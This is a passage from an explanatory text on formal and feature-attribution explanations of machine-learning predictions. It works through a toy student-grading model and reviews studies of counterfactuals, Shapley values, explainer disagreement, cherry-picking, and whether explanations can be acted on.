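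For the student, the most similar record with homework handed in is (1,1,0), so "if she handed in homework, the model would predict 'pass'" is true. The most similar record with homework handed in and no attendance is (0,1,0), so "if she handed in homework and stopped attending, the model would predict 'pass'" is false. Both results are right, but the second does not follow from the first.

Liu and Lorini prove that every contrastive set yields a true sentence of this kind. The reverse does not hold, because a true sentence can include needless changes. "If she handed in homework and passed the midterm, the model would predict 'pass'" is true, but {homework, midterm} is not a contrastive set, since either change alone would be enough.

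### Listing every closest record

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) turns this analysis into a form of explanation. A closest-world explanation uses "or" to join all the records that get a different prediction and differ from the instance in as few features as possible. The paper's running example uses the same rule and record (1,0,0) as the student model, and the explanation there is "(1,1,0) or (1,0,1)".

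The "or" reflects an old disagreement between Stalnaker, who held that there is always a single most similar world, and Lewis, who rejected this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* notes. The student's two records are equally close, so a definition that allowed only one would have to choose between them arbitrarily.

Ignatiev and colleagues shorten the list by dropping the values that each record shares with the instance, which leaves "homework or midterm". The model predicts "pass" for both records on the full list, so that list works as a strict rule. The shortened version fails as a strict rule because (0,1,0) also satisfies it, but the model does not predict "pass" for that record. The shortened version is true only if we assume that everything else stays as similar as possible, and it omits attendance, the one feature a reader would need to know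 about.

A closest-world explanation can omit a route, just as a limit on distance can. For the classmate (0,0,0), it includes only the midterm, because his other route to a "pass" takes two changes.

The main difficulty is computing the list, because a program has to find every contrastive set of the smallest size and every witness for each one. Distance here is the number of changed features, not the size of the changes. In the grading model from earlier, any quiz mark from 8.4 to 10 would raise the student's B to an A, and all of these marks are equally close. If marks can take any decimal value, the list is infinite unless the program uses ranges. Even with a complete finite list, finding the shortest equivalent formula is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

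### Changed features, witness and support

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore propose a more limited explanation, the conjunctive counterfactual, whose conditions are joined only by "and". It has three parts:

- the changed features
- a witness, which differs from the instance only in those features and gets a different prediction
- the support, a set of other features that keep their present values

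The model must give a different prediction from the original for every record that has the witness's values for the changed features and the instance's values for the support, whatever values the remaining features take. If the user has a particular foil in mind, the model must predict that foil for all of these records.

| Record | Changed features | Witness | Support | Free features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
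| (1,0,0) | homework | (1,1,0) | attendance | midterm |
| (1,0,0) | midterm | (1,0,1) | none | attendance, homework |
| (0,0,0) | midterm | (0,0,1) | none | attendance, homework |
| (0,0,0) | attendance, homework | (1,1,0) | none | midterm |

Handing in homework guarantees the student a "pass" only while she keeps attending, but passing the midterm would guarantee it whatever else she did. The top and bottom rows rely on the same fact about the model, that attendance and homework together guarantee a "pass". Attendance is part of the support for the student because she already attends, but for her classmate, who doesn't, it is a change. An instructor who sees only the changed features would advise him to attend but not mention attendance to her, although both predictions depend on it equally.

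Under this definition, the minimal sets of changed features are exactly the contrastive sets. Any contrastive set satisfies the definition if we put all the other features into the support, because the witness is then the only record left to check. Conversely, the witness of a conjunctive counterfactual shows that its changed features can change the prediction. The method's addition is the support, which is useful only if it leaves some features free.

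### Finding the support

The algorithm has two steps:

1. Find a contrastive set and a witness for it.
2. Treat the witness as a new instance and find a sufficient set for its prediction. Keep the changed features fixed throughout, and try to release each of the others. The ones that can't be released form the support.

Suppose the first step returns {homework} with the witness (1,1,0). If the program releases attendance, the solver finds the failing record (0,1,0), so attendance has to stay fixed. If it then releases the midterm, the model predicts "pass" for both possible values, so the midterm is free and the support is {attendance}.

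The program can skip the changed features in the second step because some sufficient set for the witness always contains all of them. Suppose a set fixed the witness's prediction without including one of the changed features. We could then return every feature outside the set, including that one, to its original value, and the prediction would stay changed. Fewer changes would be enough, which is impossible because a contrastive set has no needless changes.

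Ignatiev and colleagues also state that no sufficient set for the witness lies within the changed features. This is false in their own example, where {midterm} is both the changed set and a sufficient set for the witness (1,0,1). Their proof works only for sufficient sets strictly smaller than the changed set, which is all the algorithm needs.

The number of solver queries grows linearly with the number of features, but each query can be slow. The support is not always unique, and which one the program finds can depend on the order in which it tries to release features.

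The support also depends on the witness. With a quiz mark of 8.4, the student in the grading model has a weighted score of 9.02, barely enough for an A. She would lose the A if either her exam mark or her homework mark fell far enough, so both belong to the support. With a quiz mark of 10, her score is 9.5. It would still be 9, enough for an A, if she got nothing for homework, so the support contains only the exam.

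Ignatiev and colleagues offer an optional step that does this deliberately. Among the witnesses for a given contrastive set, it chooses the one with the largest margin in favour of the new class. This requires a bigger change, so the student would have to raise her quiz mark to 10 rather than 8.4.

### How long it takes

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 21 public datasets with between 7 and 60 features. They explained up to 200 predictions per dataset, 3,755 in all, for two kinds of model. The tree ensembles had 50 trees per class, and the neural networks had two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 units.

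Every conjunctive counterfactual computation finished within the five-minute limit. For the tree ensembles, it took 2.1 seconds on average, compared with 0.8 for a contrastive set alone and 1.5 for an ordinary sufficient set. For the networks, it took 0.3 seconds on average. These networks had at most 1,121 parameters, so the result is weak evidence of how long the computation would take for networks of the sizes common in practice.

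The closest-world method ran only on the tree ensembles, whose thresholds divide each numerical feature into finitely many intervals. It hit the time limit on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. The runs that finished found between 1 and 17,697 closest worlds, with a median of 19. Half of all runs took about two seconds or less, so the method is often practical, but a user can't tell in advance whether a particular student's explanation will be slow.

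### Comparison with ordinary counterfactual examples

Three methods that return a single altered record were applied to the same predictions: DiCE, Wachter's method and Growing Spheres. Growing Spheres samples random records in ever wider rings around the instance until one gets a different prediction, then undoes unnecessary changes.

| Model | Method | Features changed, on average | Features changed by conjunctive counterfactual | Cases where the conjunctive counterfactual changed no more |
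|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | DiCE | 2.3 | 2.0 | 87% |
| Trees | Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 2.0 | 95% |
| Trees | Wachter | 20.6 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Networks | DiCE | 2.1 | 2.1 | 80% |
| Networks | Growing Spheres | 9.8 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Networks | Wachter | 20.1 | 2.0 | 99.7% |

Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking. Wachter's method minimizes the total size of the changes rather than their number, so its poor result is unsurprising. DiCE is the relevant comparison, and its results are close to those of the conjunctive counterfactual. The last column counts ties in favor of the conjunctive counterfactual, and DiCE did clearly better on some datasets. On the promoters DNA dataset, DiCE changed an average of 4.2 features in the network's input, while the conjunctive counterfactual changed 6.1. This can happen because a contrastive set isn't necessarily the smallest one.

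The comparison also does not show that the new method is needed, since a program can compute a sufficient set for any record, including one that DiCE returns. Ignatiev and colleagues did this for records from all three methods. DiCE's extended records left almost as many features free as the conjunctive counterfactuals did. The shares were 57.3% and 58.3% for the trees, and 22.1% and 22.2% for the networks, where the conjunctive counterfactuals used the improved witnesses.

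However, the sufficient set sometimes omitted a feature that DiCE had changed. This happened for 22.6% of DiCE's records for the trees and 9.2% for the networks. With Wachter's method, the rates were 99.2% and 82.6%. Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the omissions make the extended records less practical, because the guarantee no longer matches the advice.

The omissions are useful because any feature the sufficient set omits can return to its original value without affecting the new prediction. This follows from the same reasoning that let the algorithm skip the changed features. Suppose DiCE again returns (0,0,1) for the student (1,0,0), which would have her pass the midterm and stop attending. The sufficient set for that record is {midterm}, so we can drop the advice to stop attending and keep the guarantee.

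Extending an ordinary counterfactual example therefore produces both a guarantee and a list of unnecessary changes. The remaining changes may still not be minimal, since only the conjunctive method proves minimality. But a college that already uses DiCE could get most of the benefit by adding the second step.

### One change and seventeen conditions

The median number of changed features was one for both kinds of model. The median support had 7 features for the trees and 17 for the networks, in datasets with about 27 features on average. So a typical full explanation for a network would give an instructor one thing to change about a student and 17 others to keep unchanged.

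The guarantee was also narrower for the networks. On average, only 17.4% of their features were free, and in 21.8% of cases none were. In those cases the support contains every unchanged feature, so the proof covers only the witness, which could be checked by running the model on it. Choosing witnesses with a larger margin reduced the share of such cases to 11.8%, but the median support shrank only from 17 features to 16. Even with these witnesses, 66% of the guarantees on the shuttle dataset covered a single record, while none did on the spam dataset.

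The higher figure for the trees, 58.3% free features, includes features that the trees never use. The model for the promoters dataset uses only one of 58 features, so the other 57 are free in every explanation. They raise the average but give little information about the prediction. Among the features that the tree ensembles did use, 48.9% were free.

### Whether to show the support

Most displays of counterfactual examples show only what changes. Whether "handing in homework would change the prediction to 'pass'" is faithful to the model depends on how the instructor understands it. It is true if she takes it to mean that the model would predict "pass" if only that value in the student's record changed, and it is also true on Stalnaker and Lewis's analysis of "if" sentences. But it is false if she takes it to mean that the model will predict "pass" for any student who hands in homework,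 or for this student whatever else the student does.

A good reason to show the support is that records change before people can act on an explanation. In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) studied what happens when circumstances beyond a person's control, such as inflation or illness, alter that person's features in the meantime. They treated the features to change separately from the ones to keep. In their experiments on five datasets, such disturbances could make the advised change much harder or even impossible. A search can take likely disturbances into account, but they found this far more reliable for the features to change than for the ones to keep, which a display usually leaves out.

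Virgolin and Fracaros note that some of the features to keep may be irrelevant, so checking them is wasted effort. The support separates the relevant features from the irrelevant ones. If the student starts handing in homework, her attendance and midterm result are both features to keep, but only her attendance is relevant.

In an example from Liu and Lorini, a bank's model accepts loan applicants who are employed and who are also either male or property owners. Alice is employed, but she is a woman who rents, so the model rejects her. Buying property would change the decision only if she stayed employed, so her employment is the support. If the bank tells her only about the property, she could buy a flat, leave her job and be rejected again.

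On the other hand, people rarely state all the conditions that an "if" sentence depends on. They don't add "provided there is oxygen" when talking about a match, because the listener already assumes it. A list of 17 conditions would hide the one piece of advice the instructor can use. She might also mistake the listed conditions for things to work on, when the student already does them.

Even a short support is easy to misread, because it guarantees the new prediction but may not be necessary for it. If the student hands in homework, stops attending and passes the midterm, the model predicts "pass" although she has broken the condition. The support can also include features that pose little practical risk, because a feature belongs to it if any value could undo the change, even one the student is very unlikely to have. In the grading model, the support includes the exam mark because the student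 would lose her A with a much lower mark, but her exam may be over and the mark final.

The support also doesn't show whether its conditions will hold. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem for the match. Suppose someone is guarding against fire and will strike the match only if it is wet. The match is in fact dry, and a dry match lights when struck, but "if he struck it, it would light" now seems false. The same problem arises for the student who can find time for homework only by skipping class. Her instructor can correctly conclude from the support that her attendance has to stay the same, but whether it will depends on her week, which the model has no information about.

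A short qualification avoids most of these difficulties: "If she handed in homework and everything else in her record stayed the same, the model would predict 'pass'." This is faithful and fits on one line however many features there are. But it is stricter than necessary, because it also holds the midterm fixed, and the instructor can't tell from it which condition to watch. Naming the feature is better when the support contains only one, as it does for this student. If the support contains 17 of 27 features, "everything else stayed the same" is nearly as informative as the list and much easier to read, and the display can offer the list to anyone who wants to check it.

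## When several explanations of the same prediction are all defensible

Two programs can explain the same prediction of the same model differently without either being wrong. An instructor who asks why the student (1,0,0) has a predicted "fail" might get "homework" from one program, "the midterm" from another, and scores for all three features from a third. What she should make of this depends on why the answers differ, and there are three possible reasons:

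- One question can have several correct answers. The student has two contrastive sets, {homework} and {midterm}, so a program that reports either one is right about what could change the prediction.
- The programs may answer different questions. The answer to what fixes the prediction is homework and the midterm together, while the answer to what could change it is either one alone.
- A program may be wrong or unstable. Its search may have stopped too early, it may have explained a surrogate, or it may rely on random samples that differ from run to run.

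More computing time helps only with the last of these. An exhaustive search would still find both of the student's contrastive sets, and its list of what fixes the prediction would still be longer than its list of what changes it.

### Shapley values for one student

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team members and the prediction is the winnings. The calculation reveals the student's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the probability of a "pass". Each feature's effect depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so the calculation averages over all possible orders.

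Suppose all eight records are equally likely. The probability of a "pass" is 5/8 before we know anything about the student and 0 once we know all three features.

| Order in which we reveal the features | Probability of "pass" | Attendance | Homework | Midterm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attendance, homework, midterm | 5/8, 3/4, 1/2, 0 | +1/8 | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| attendance, midterm, homework | 5/8, 3/4, 1/2, 0 | +1/8 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
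| homework, attendance, midterm | 5/8, 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| homework, midterm, attendance | 5/8, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0 | −1/8 | −1/2 |
| midterm, attendance, homework | 5/8, 1/4, 1/2, 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 | −3/8 |
| midterm, homework, attendance | 5/8, 1/4, 0, 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −3/8 |
| Average | | +1/12 | −7/24 | −10/24 |

The three averages add up to −5/8, the whole drop from 5/8 to 0. In general, let v(S) be the probability of a "pass" once we know the features in the set S, and let n be the number of features. The score of feature i is then the sum of

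|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

over all sets S that don't contain i. The function v is called the characteristic function, and a different v gives different Shapley values.

The procedure for credit notices described earlier also averages over orders, but it starts from one reference applicant rather than from all possible records. If the reference is a student who did everything, attendance gets a score of 0, because she attends too. So "attendance raised her chances by 1/12" and "attendance made no difference" can both be correct, since they compare her with different people. The scores also depend on the rates in the class. With class A's rates, where only 10% of students passed the midterm, her scores are about +0.05 for attendance, −0.43 for homework and −0.08 for the midterm. Most students there did not pass the midterm, so learning that she didn't either hardly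 changes the expected prediction.

The table also shows how instability arises. With many features, a program can't go through every order, so it samples some. If it sampled only the second row or only the fifth, it would rank homework above the midterm, contrary to the exact averages. One variant, PermutationSHAP, goes through each sampled order forwards and then backwards. For this student, averaging any order with its reverse ranks the midterm first, although the scores still vary with the order sampled.

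### The dispute about irrelevant features

Attendance has a score of +1/12, but it is in none of the student's sufficient or contrastive sets. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that scores like this mislead people. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. By the duality between the two kinds of sets, an irrelevant feature belongs to no contrastive set either. An irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction, as long as the features in any one sufficient set keep their values. They conclude that such a feature is unimportant for the prediction and that a measure of importance should not rank it above relevant features.

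The student's scores at least rank attendance last, but in Marques-Silva and Huang's own example, the irrelevant feature ranks first. Their model has four yes-or-no features and predicts 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. For the instance (0,0,0,0), it predicts 0. The only sufficient set is {2,3,4}, and the contrastive sets are {2}, {3} and {4}, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, and the other three features have values of −0.12 each.

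To see how often this happens, they examined every possible model with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always make the same prediction. That leaves 65,534 models with 16 possible inputs each, or 1,048,544 predictions to explain.

| Problem | Share of models with at least one case | Number of cases | Cases as a share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 | 75% |
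| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 | 10% |
| A relevant feature has a score of 0 | 11.90% | 43,008 | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score | 1.90% | 1,664 | 0.2% |

The shares of affected models are high partly because a model counts as affected if just one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. Every model also counts equally, though most are arbitrary patterns that nobody would expect to learn from data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no features, but it leaves the question of how common such models are to later research.

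One reply to the critics is that attendance does matter for this student, because it supports the homework change. The same reply works for the four-feature example. Switching feature 2, 3 or 4 to 1 changes the prediction only if feature 1 stays at 0, so feature 1 supports every change that works, and it seems wrong to call such a feature unimportant.

A second reply is that attendance has a positive score, so it counts toward a "pass", and nobody would cite it as a reason for "fail". Marques-Silva and Huang reject this because an irrelevant feature plays no part in fixing or changing the prediction, whatever the sign of its score. They also found 11,776 cases (about 1%) in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one with the same sign.

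Neither reply covers every case, even in the student model. A classmate with the record (0,1,1) skips class, hands in homework and passed the midterm. The model predicts "pass", and {midterm} is his only sufficient set and his only contrastive set. If he had failed the midterm, the model would predict "fail" with or without homework, because he doesn't attend. So homework isn't part of the support either, but it still has a score of +1/24, with the same sign as the midterm's +10/24.

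That score is a correct answer to a different question. Learning only that a student hands in homework raises the probability of a "pass" from 5/8 to 3/4, and the average over orders includes this rise. The theory guarantees a score of 0 only if learning a feature's value never changes the probability, whatever else we already know. Advocates of Shapley values have described this guarantee more loosely, as a score of 0 for any feature with no influence on the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) treats that description as disproved and doubts that the scores could have any meaning that wouldn't mislead people. The first point is fair if "influence" means relevance in the logical sense. The second goes too far because the scores have a definite meaning, though not the one an instructor has in mind when she asks why the model predicted "fail".

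In the critics' later work, *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the limitations come from the usual choice of characteristic function, v, rather than from Shapley's method, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews "corrected SHAP scores" whose v is based on logical explanations. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if holding the features in S fixes the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. The student (1,0,0) then gets 0 for attendance and 1/2 each for homework and the midterm. The classmate (0,0,0), for whom counting DiCE's changes gave three equal scores, gets 1/6 for attendance, 1/6 for homework and 2/3 for the midterm. His scores reflect that changing the midterm alone would change his prediction, but they don't show that his other two features have to change together.

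The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They hide the student's dependence on attendance, which the usual scores at least suggest. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) acknowledges that sets of features can carry important information even when they don't fix the prediction, and proposes scores that take these sets into account. Computing time is another obstacle. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no measure that always gives irrelevant features a score of 0 can be tractable.

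Software also has to estimate the chosen scores accurately. Marques-Silva and Huang report experiments that suggest little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of SHAP. If that holds more widely, an instructor who compares SHAP with a logical explanation may see differences that arise both because the two address different questions and because SHAP's estimates are wrong, and she has no easy way to separate these causes.

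### Five explainers and five courses

In 2022, Swamy and colleagues measured how much explanations of predictions about students differ in practice. They used five online courses that the Swiss university EPFL ran between 2013 and 2015: two editions of a course on digital signal processing, and one course each on geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. They trained a separate recurrent neural network, which processes a student's weeks in sequence, for each course, using the same design each time. The inputs were 42 features per week, such as the number of videos watched, clicks on quizzes and time between sessions.

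The logs covered 75,992 students. Many had left within two weeks, and a simple model could identify them from their first grades, so Swamy and colleagues removed them and kept 19,805. The counterfactual methods took up to half an hour to explain one prediction, so the team explained 100 predictions per course, for 50 students who passed and 50 who failed, spread evenly from confident predictions to wrong ones.

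They applied LIME, two versions of SHAP (KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP), CEM and DiCE to the same networks and students, and scaled all scores to lie between 0 and 1. Then they compared the scores in three ways:

- Principal component analysis condenses each long list of scores into two numbers, so that similar lists appear close together on a chart.
- Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features. It is 1 if two methods rank them identically and −1 if one ranking reverses the other.
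- The Jensen-Shannon distance compares the scores themselves, treated as shares of a total. It is 0 if the shares are identical.

On the chart, the points clustered by explanation method, not by course. The two versions of SHAP nearly overlapped, as expected, and DiCE was close to them. LIME was far from the other methods in every comparison, and CEM was also distant in the Jensen-Shannon comparison. The details varied by course. For the microcontroller course, the rankings of all methods except LIME correlated strongly. For the first signal processing course, DiCE was much closer to SHAP than to CEM, even though DiCE and CEM both search for altered inputs.

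Swamy and colleagues concluded that the choice of explainer affects the scores much more than the course does. In the first signal processing course, LIME gave high scores to a few features, all in the second half of the course, whereas CEM also highlighted the first week. The five methods' lists of top five features overlapped somewhat, containing 13 different features in total rather than the 25 that complete disagreement would have produced.

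The finding is sound as a description of what instructors would have seen, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was error. For the student (1,0,0), the Shapley values, ignoring signs, give shares of 2/19, 7/19 and 10/19. If DiCE returns the homework record and the midterm record, its shares are 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The Jensen-Shannon distance between these two sets of shares is about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though both methods have worked perfectly. Some of the clustering may also come from how each method distributes its scores. A method that always gives high scores to a few features will produce similar-looking lists for every course, even if the features differ.

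Swamy and colleagues also tried to find out which explanations were right. They knew which weeks of the first signal processing course prepared students for later ones, so they trained new networks to predict performance on the assignments in weeks 5 and 9 and checked whether the explanations pointed to the weeks that taught the required skills. LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all partly showed the link from week 4 to week 5. For week 9, which builds on weeks 5 and 6, LIME did not show the link and the other two showed only traces of it. But Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not have used these links, in which case a faithful explanation should not show them. The check therefore tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

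In her thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), Swamy again reports systematic disagreement between explainers and adds that educators disagreed about which explanations to trust. She explores training methods that might make explainers more consistent, but mainly turns to models that people can interpret directly, which need no separate explainer. Even a model like this can have several correct explanations for one prediction. The student rule, for example, is completely readable but still has two contrastive sets for the student (1,0,0).

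### Keeping what two methods share

A natural response to disagreement is to act only on features that more than one method identifies. Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, developed such a procedure for a course on data structures and algorithms at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Their data covered 244 students over four semesters, each with up to 42 assessment scores. They trained a recurrent network on the first three semesters and tested it on the 67 students in the fourth. The network makes a new prediction after each assessment from the fifth onward, so they could also track whether an explanation from early in the semester still holds once later scores are added.

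For each student at risk, the instructor gets one explanation from a version of SHAP and one from DiCE. If the explanations share any assessments, the instructor targets those for extra help. If they share none, she chooses between SHAP's explanation of what contributed to the prediction and DiCE's explanation of what would change it, and can check her choice against a list of assessments that both methods rank highly for the whole course. Lu and colleagues describe agreement as a heuristic that increases confidence, not as evidence that an assessment causes students to pass or fail.

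The procedure can remove bad advice. Suppose DiCE again returns (0,0,1) for the student (1,0,0), changing both attendance and the midterm. SHAP's top two features for her are the midterm and homework. Only the midterm is on both lists, so the procedure drops the needless change to attendance.

Keeping only the features that both methods name can also break up advice that works only as a whole. The classmate (0,0,0) could pass by both attending and handing in homework, and DiCE might return just that record. His Shapley values are −11/24 for the midterm and −1/12 each for attendance and homework, so SHAP's top two are the midterm and whichever of the other two the software lists first. If that is attendance, it is the only feature the two explanations share, but attending without handing in homework would still leave him with a predicted "fail". Both explanations are correct, but they answer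 different questions.

Agreement between methods doesn't prove faithfulness either, because two methods can fail for the same reason. Lu and colleagues note that strongly correlated scores can distort both SHAP and DiCE. Developers can also cause such failures on purpose. LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person's data. Earlier researchers showed that a model can detect these inputs and give harmless predictions for them, while still discriminating against real people. LIME and SHAP might then both make the model look fair.

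### Stable rankings for a whole class

An explanation is hard to rely on if retraining the model on slightly different data changes it. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. They used two datasets from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, with 18,022 and 2,062 students, and trained an ensemble of decision trees on 13 features, including past accuracy, time between exercises and difficulty. They ranked the features by their SHAP scores across all predictions.

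SHAP's feature rankings hardly changed across different data splits, random seeds and two ways of treating the features not yet revealed, with Spearman correlations between 0.989 and 1. Removing the top-ranked features and retraining the model also reduced its accuracy more than removing random ones. However, rankings from two other importance measures did about as well on this test, so it doesn't show that SHAP's ranking is more faithful than theirs.

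This result doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues, who compared different kinds of explainers, while Padi and colleagues varied the data and settings for one kind. What matters more for an instructor is that a ranking averaged over all predictions can be perfectly stable and still be wrong about a particular student. In the student model, the average size of the Shapley values over all eight records is 3/8 for the midterm and 1/8 each for attendance and homework. This ranking can't vary, because it includes every possible record. It ties attendance and homework, but for the student (1,0,0) the homework score is three and a half times as large as the attendance score and has the opposite sign. Padi and colleagues did not test explanations of individual predictions, and they describe their examples of single students as illustrative only.

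Their study also includes an explanation that exposed a fault. In an early version, the feature for skill difficulty accidentally encoded the correct answer. It accounted for 36% of total SHAP importance, and the feature-removal test failed until they fixed the error. An instructor who read that ranking might have concluded that difficulty drives student performance, when the feature ranked high mainly because it gave the model the answers.

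### Choosing the convenient explanation

When a prediction has several correct explanations, the provider can pick whichever one suits its interests. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warned that explanations which highlight a few features give decision makers unchecked power. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) ran ten counterfactual algorithms on one applicant from an Australian credit dataset and got widely varying explanations.

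*Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) examined the problem on a larger scale, applying ten counterfactual methods, along with SHAP and the rule-based method Anchors, to two kinds of models on 40 datasets. This produced more than 192,000 explanations. Disagreement was high, and a provider could choose among the explanations to include features they wanted to show and leave out features they wanted to hide. Both the dataset and the type of algorithm strongly affected how much the explanations disagreed. Swamy and colleagues found that the course mattered little, but their five courses all used the same 42 features, so the courses were much more alike than 40 unrelated datasets.

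Brughmans and colleagues note that whether having several explanations is harmful depends on the interests involved. A doctor and a patient usually want the same thing, and several explanations may help them. When a rejected applicant wants to contest a university's decision, their interests conflict, and the university has a reason to give the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define cherry-picking precisely. The provider's models and explanation methods produce a set of candidate explanations for an instance. A utility function scores the candidates, for example by how few features they change, and a fixed rule breaks ties. The provider cherry-picks if it gives any explanation other than the one ranked first.

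The definition has an awkward consequence, which they illustrate with a loan applicant who is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. One candidate explanation changes her income to €28,000 and her gender to male. Another changes her income to €26,000, her job to permanent and her age to 31. If the rule is to change as few features as possible, the bank should report the explanation that mentions gender. But if the bank looks at the candidates and then announces that it ranks them by scaled distance, the other explanation comes first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Distance is a respectable criterion, so nobody who sees only the announced rule can tell that the bank chose it to hide the role of gender.

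A college could do the same with the student (1,0,0). If it doesn't want to admit how heavily its model relies on one exam, it can weight the changes by the standard deviations in class A, so that the change in homework counts as the smaller one. The explanation would still be true and would follow a standard rule.

Hinns and colleagues also tested how easily an auditor could catch a provider who hides features. They explained predictions from a census dataset with DiCE and suppressed any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimize distance, an auditor who reran the procedure could see that some explanations were not the best available. When the provider claimed to minimize the number of changes, there were no discrepancies in the first ten cases and only eight in the first 100.

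If the auditor doesn't know the random seeds, even average quality is a poor guide. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, one with all features and one without the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by this measure. DiCE's random search stops at the first record that works, and restricting the features can keep it from making needless changes.

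Auditors have an advantage when the model is simple. A linear model can't approve only men with low incomes and women with high incomes. If a bank says its model is linear but its explanations together imply such a pattern, either that claim or at least one of the explanations must be false. With a large neural network, almost any set of explanations is possible.

### Several answers or a declared rule

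Wachter and colleagues suggested early on that several different counterfactual examples may serve people better than the closest one alone. This works well for the student (1,0,0), because an instructor who sees both the homework change and the midterm change knows every minimal set of features that could change the prediction. It works less well if the provider decides which answers to show, since the provider could choose three examples out of fifty that seem balanced but all leave out the same feature. A complete list prevents such selection, but like some closest-world explanations, it may be far too long to read.

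Hinns and colleagues prefer to limit the provider's freedom before anyone computes an explanation. They recommend that providers disclose all settings, random seeds and computing budgets, that a policy determine the seeds in advance, and that regulators agree on standards for each field, such as banking. An auditor can then check the result by rerunning the procedure. A matching result doesn't prove that the provider was honest, because the provider may have tried many procedures privately and disclosed only the one with the most convenient results. A standard set by someone else, before the provider has seen the explanations, largely prevents this.

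A declared rule makes the choice predictable, but it doesn't make the chosen explanation more faithful than the ones it leaves out. If a college always reported the smallest change as weighted by class A's rates, the student's instructor would always read about homework and never about the midterm. The rule should therefore specify how to handle ties and near-ties. Hinns and colleagues accept an arbitrary tie-break if it is fixed, and treat frequent ties as a sign that the rule is too coarse. An instructor would find it more useful to see the tied answers together, with a note that either change alone would be enough.

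## From the model's reasons to a decision about a student

An instructor who reads that the model would have predicted "pass" if the student had handed in homework will probably want to do something about the homework. Getting from that explanation to a decision takes an argument with four premises:

1. If this feature changed and the rest of the record did not, the model would predict "pass".
2. Someone can bring the change about in time.
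3. The other features that the new prediction depends on stay as they are.
4. The student's real chance of passing rises along with the predicted one.

If all four premises are true, it makes sense to act on the feature. A faithful explanation guarantees only the first. Using the model's rule alone, a solver can prove that {homework} is a contrastive set for the student (1,0,0), but the rule contains no information about deadlines, the student's week or how people learn. A support also shows which other features matter to the new prediction, but not whether they will stay the same. The other three premises are about the student and the course, and the instructor needs separate evidence for them.

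### Features that someone can change

An explanation can have a strong guarantee and still be useless to the student. For the student (1,0,0), the midterm change has a stronger guarantee than the homework change because it needs no support, but the midterm took place weeks ago and the student can no longer change the result. If the college offers a resit and records the new result under the same feature, the student can act on the midterm, even though the model has not changed.

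An actionable feature is one that the person advised can change, so whether a feature is actionable depends on who receives the advice. A student can hand in homework. Her instructor can't do that for her, but can send a reminder, extend a deadline or set shorter assignments. Barocas and colleagues point out more generally that a new feature value doesn't specify an action. A loan applicant who learns that he needs a higher income could look for another job, ask for a raise or work more hours. Forbidding changes to a person's age or to last month's exam result removes impossible advice, but it doesn't show how to achieve the changes that remain.

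The most useful feature to mention also depends on timing. In another of their examples, an applicant could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of grueling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job, income is more useful. A distance measure that ignores time can't distinguish these cases. The same problem affects models of online courses that count activity separately for each week, because a student in week 6 can no longer add clicks to week 2.

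Clicks can also be only loosely tied to the behavior that an instructor has in mind, since a student can raise the count by working through a quiz or by reloading a page. Sessions per week have the same problem, because someone who studies for three hours every Sunday can instead log in on three days for an hour each, which triples the number of sessions without adding any study. Barocas and colleagues treat such gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions, in which the person changes the feature in a different way from the one the adviser assumed.

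### Changes that bring other changes with them

Real actions often change several features at once. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and an explanation tells a rejected applicant what income he would need. That income is correct only if his length of employment stays the same. Barocas and colleagues point out that an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also resets his length of employment, so he may still be refused credit after reaching the recommended income. If he waits for a raise instead, both features increase, and a smaller raise than the explanation suggests may be enough.

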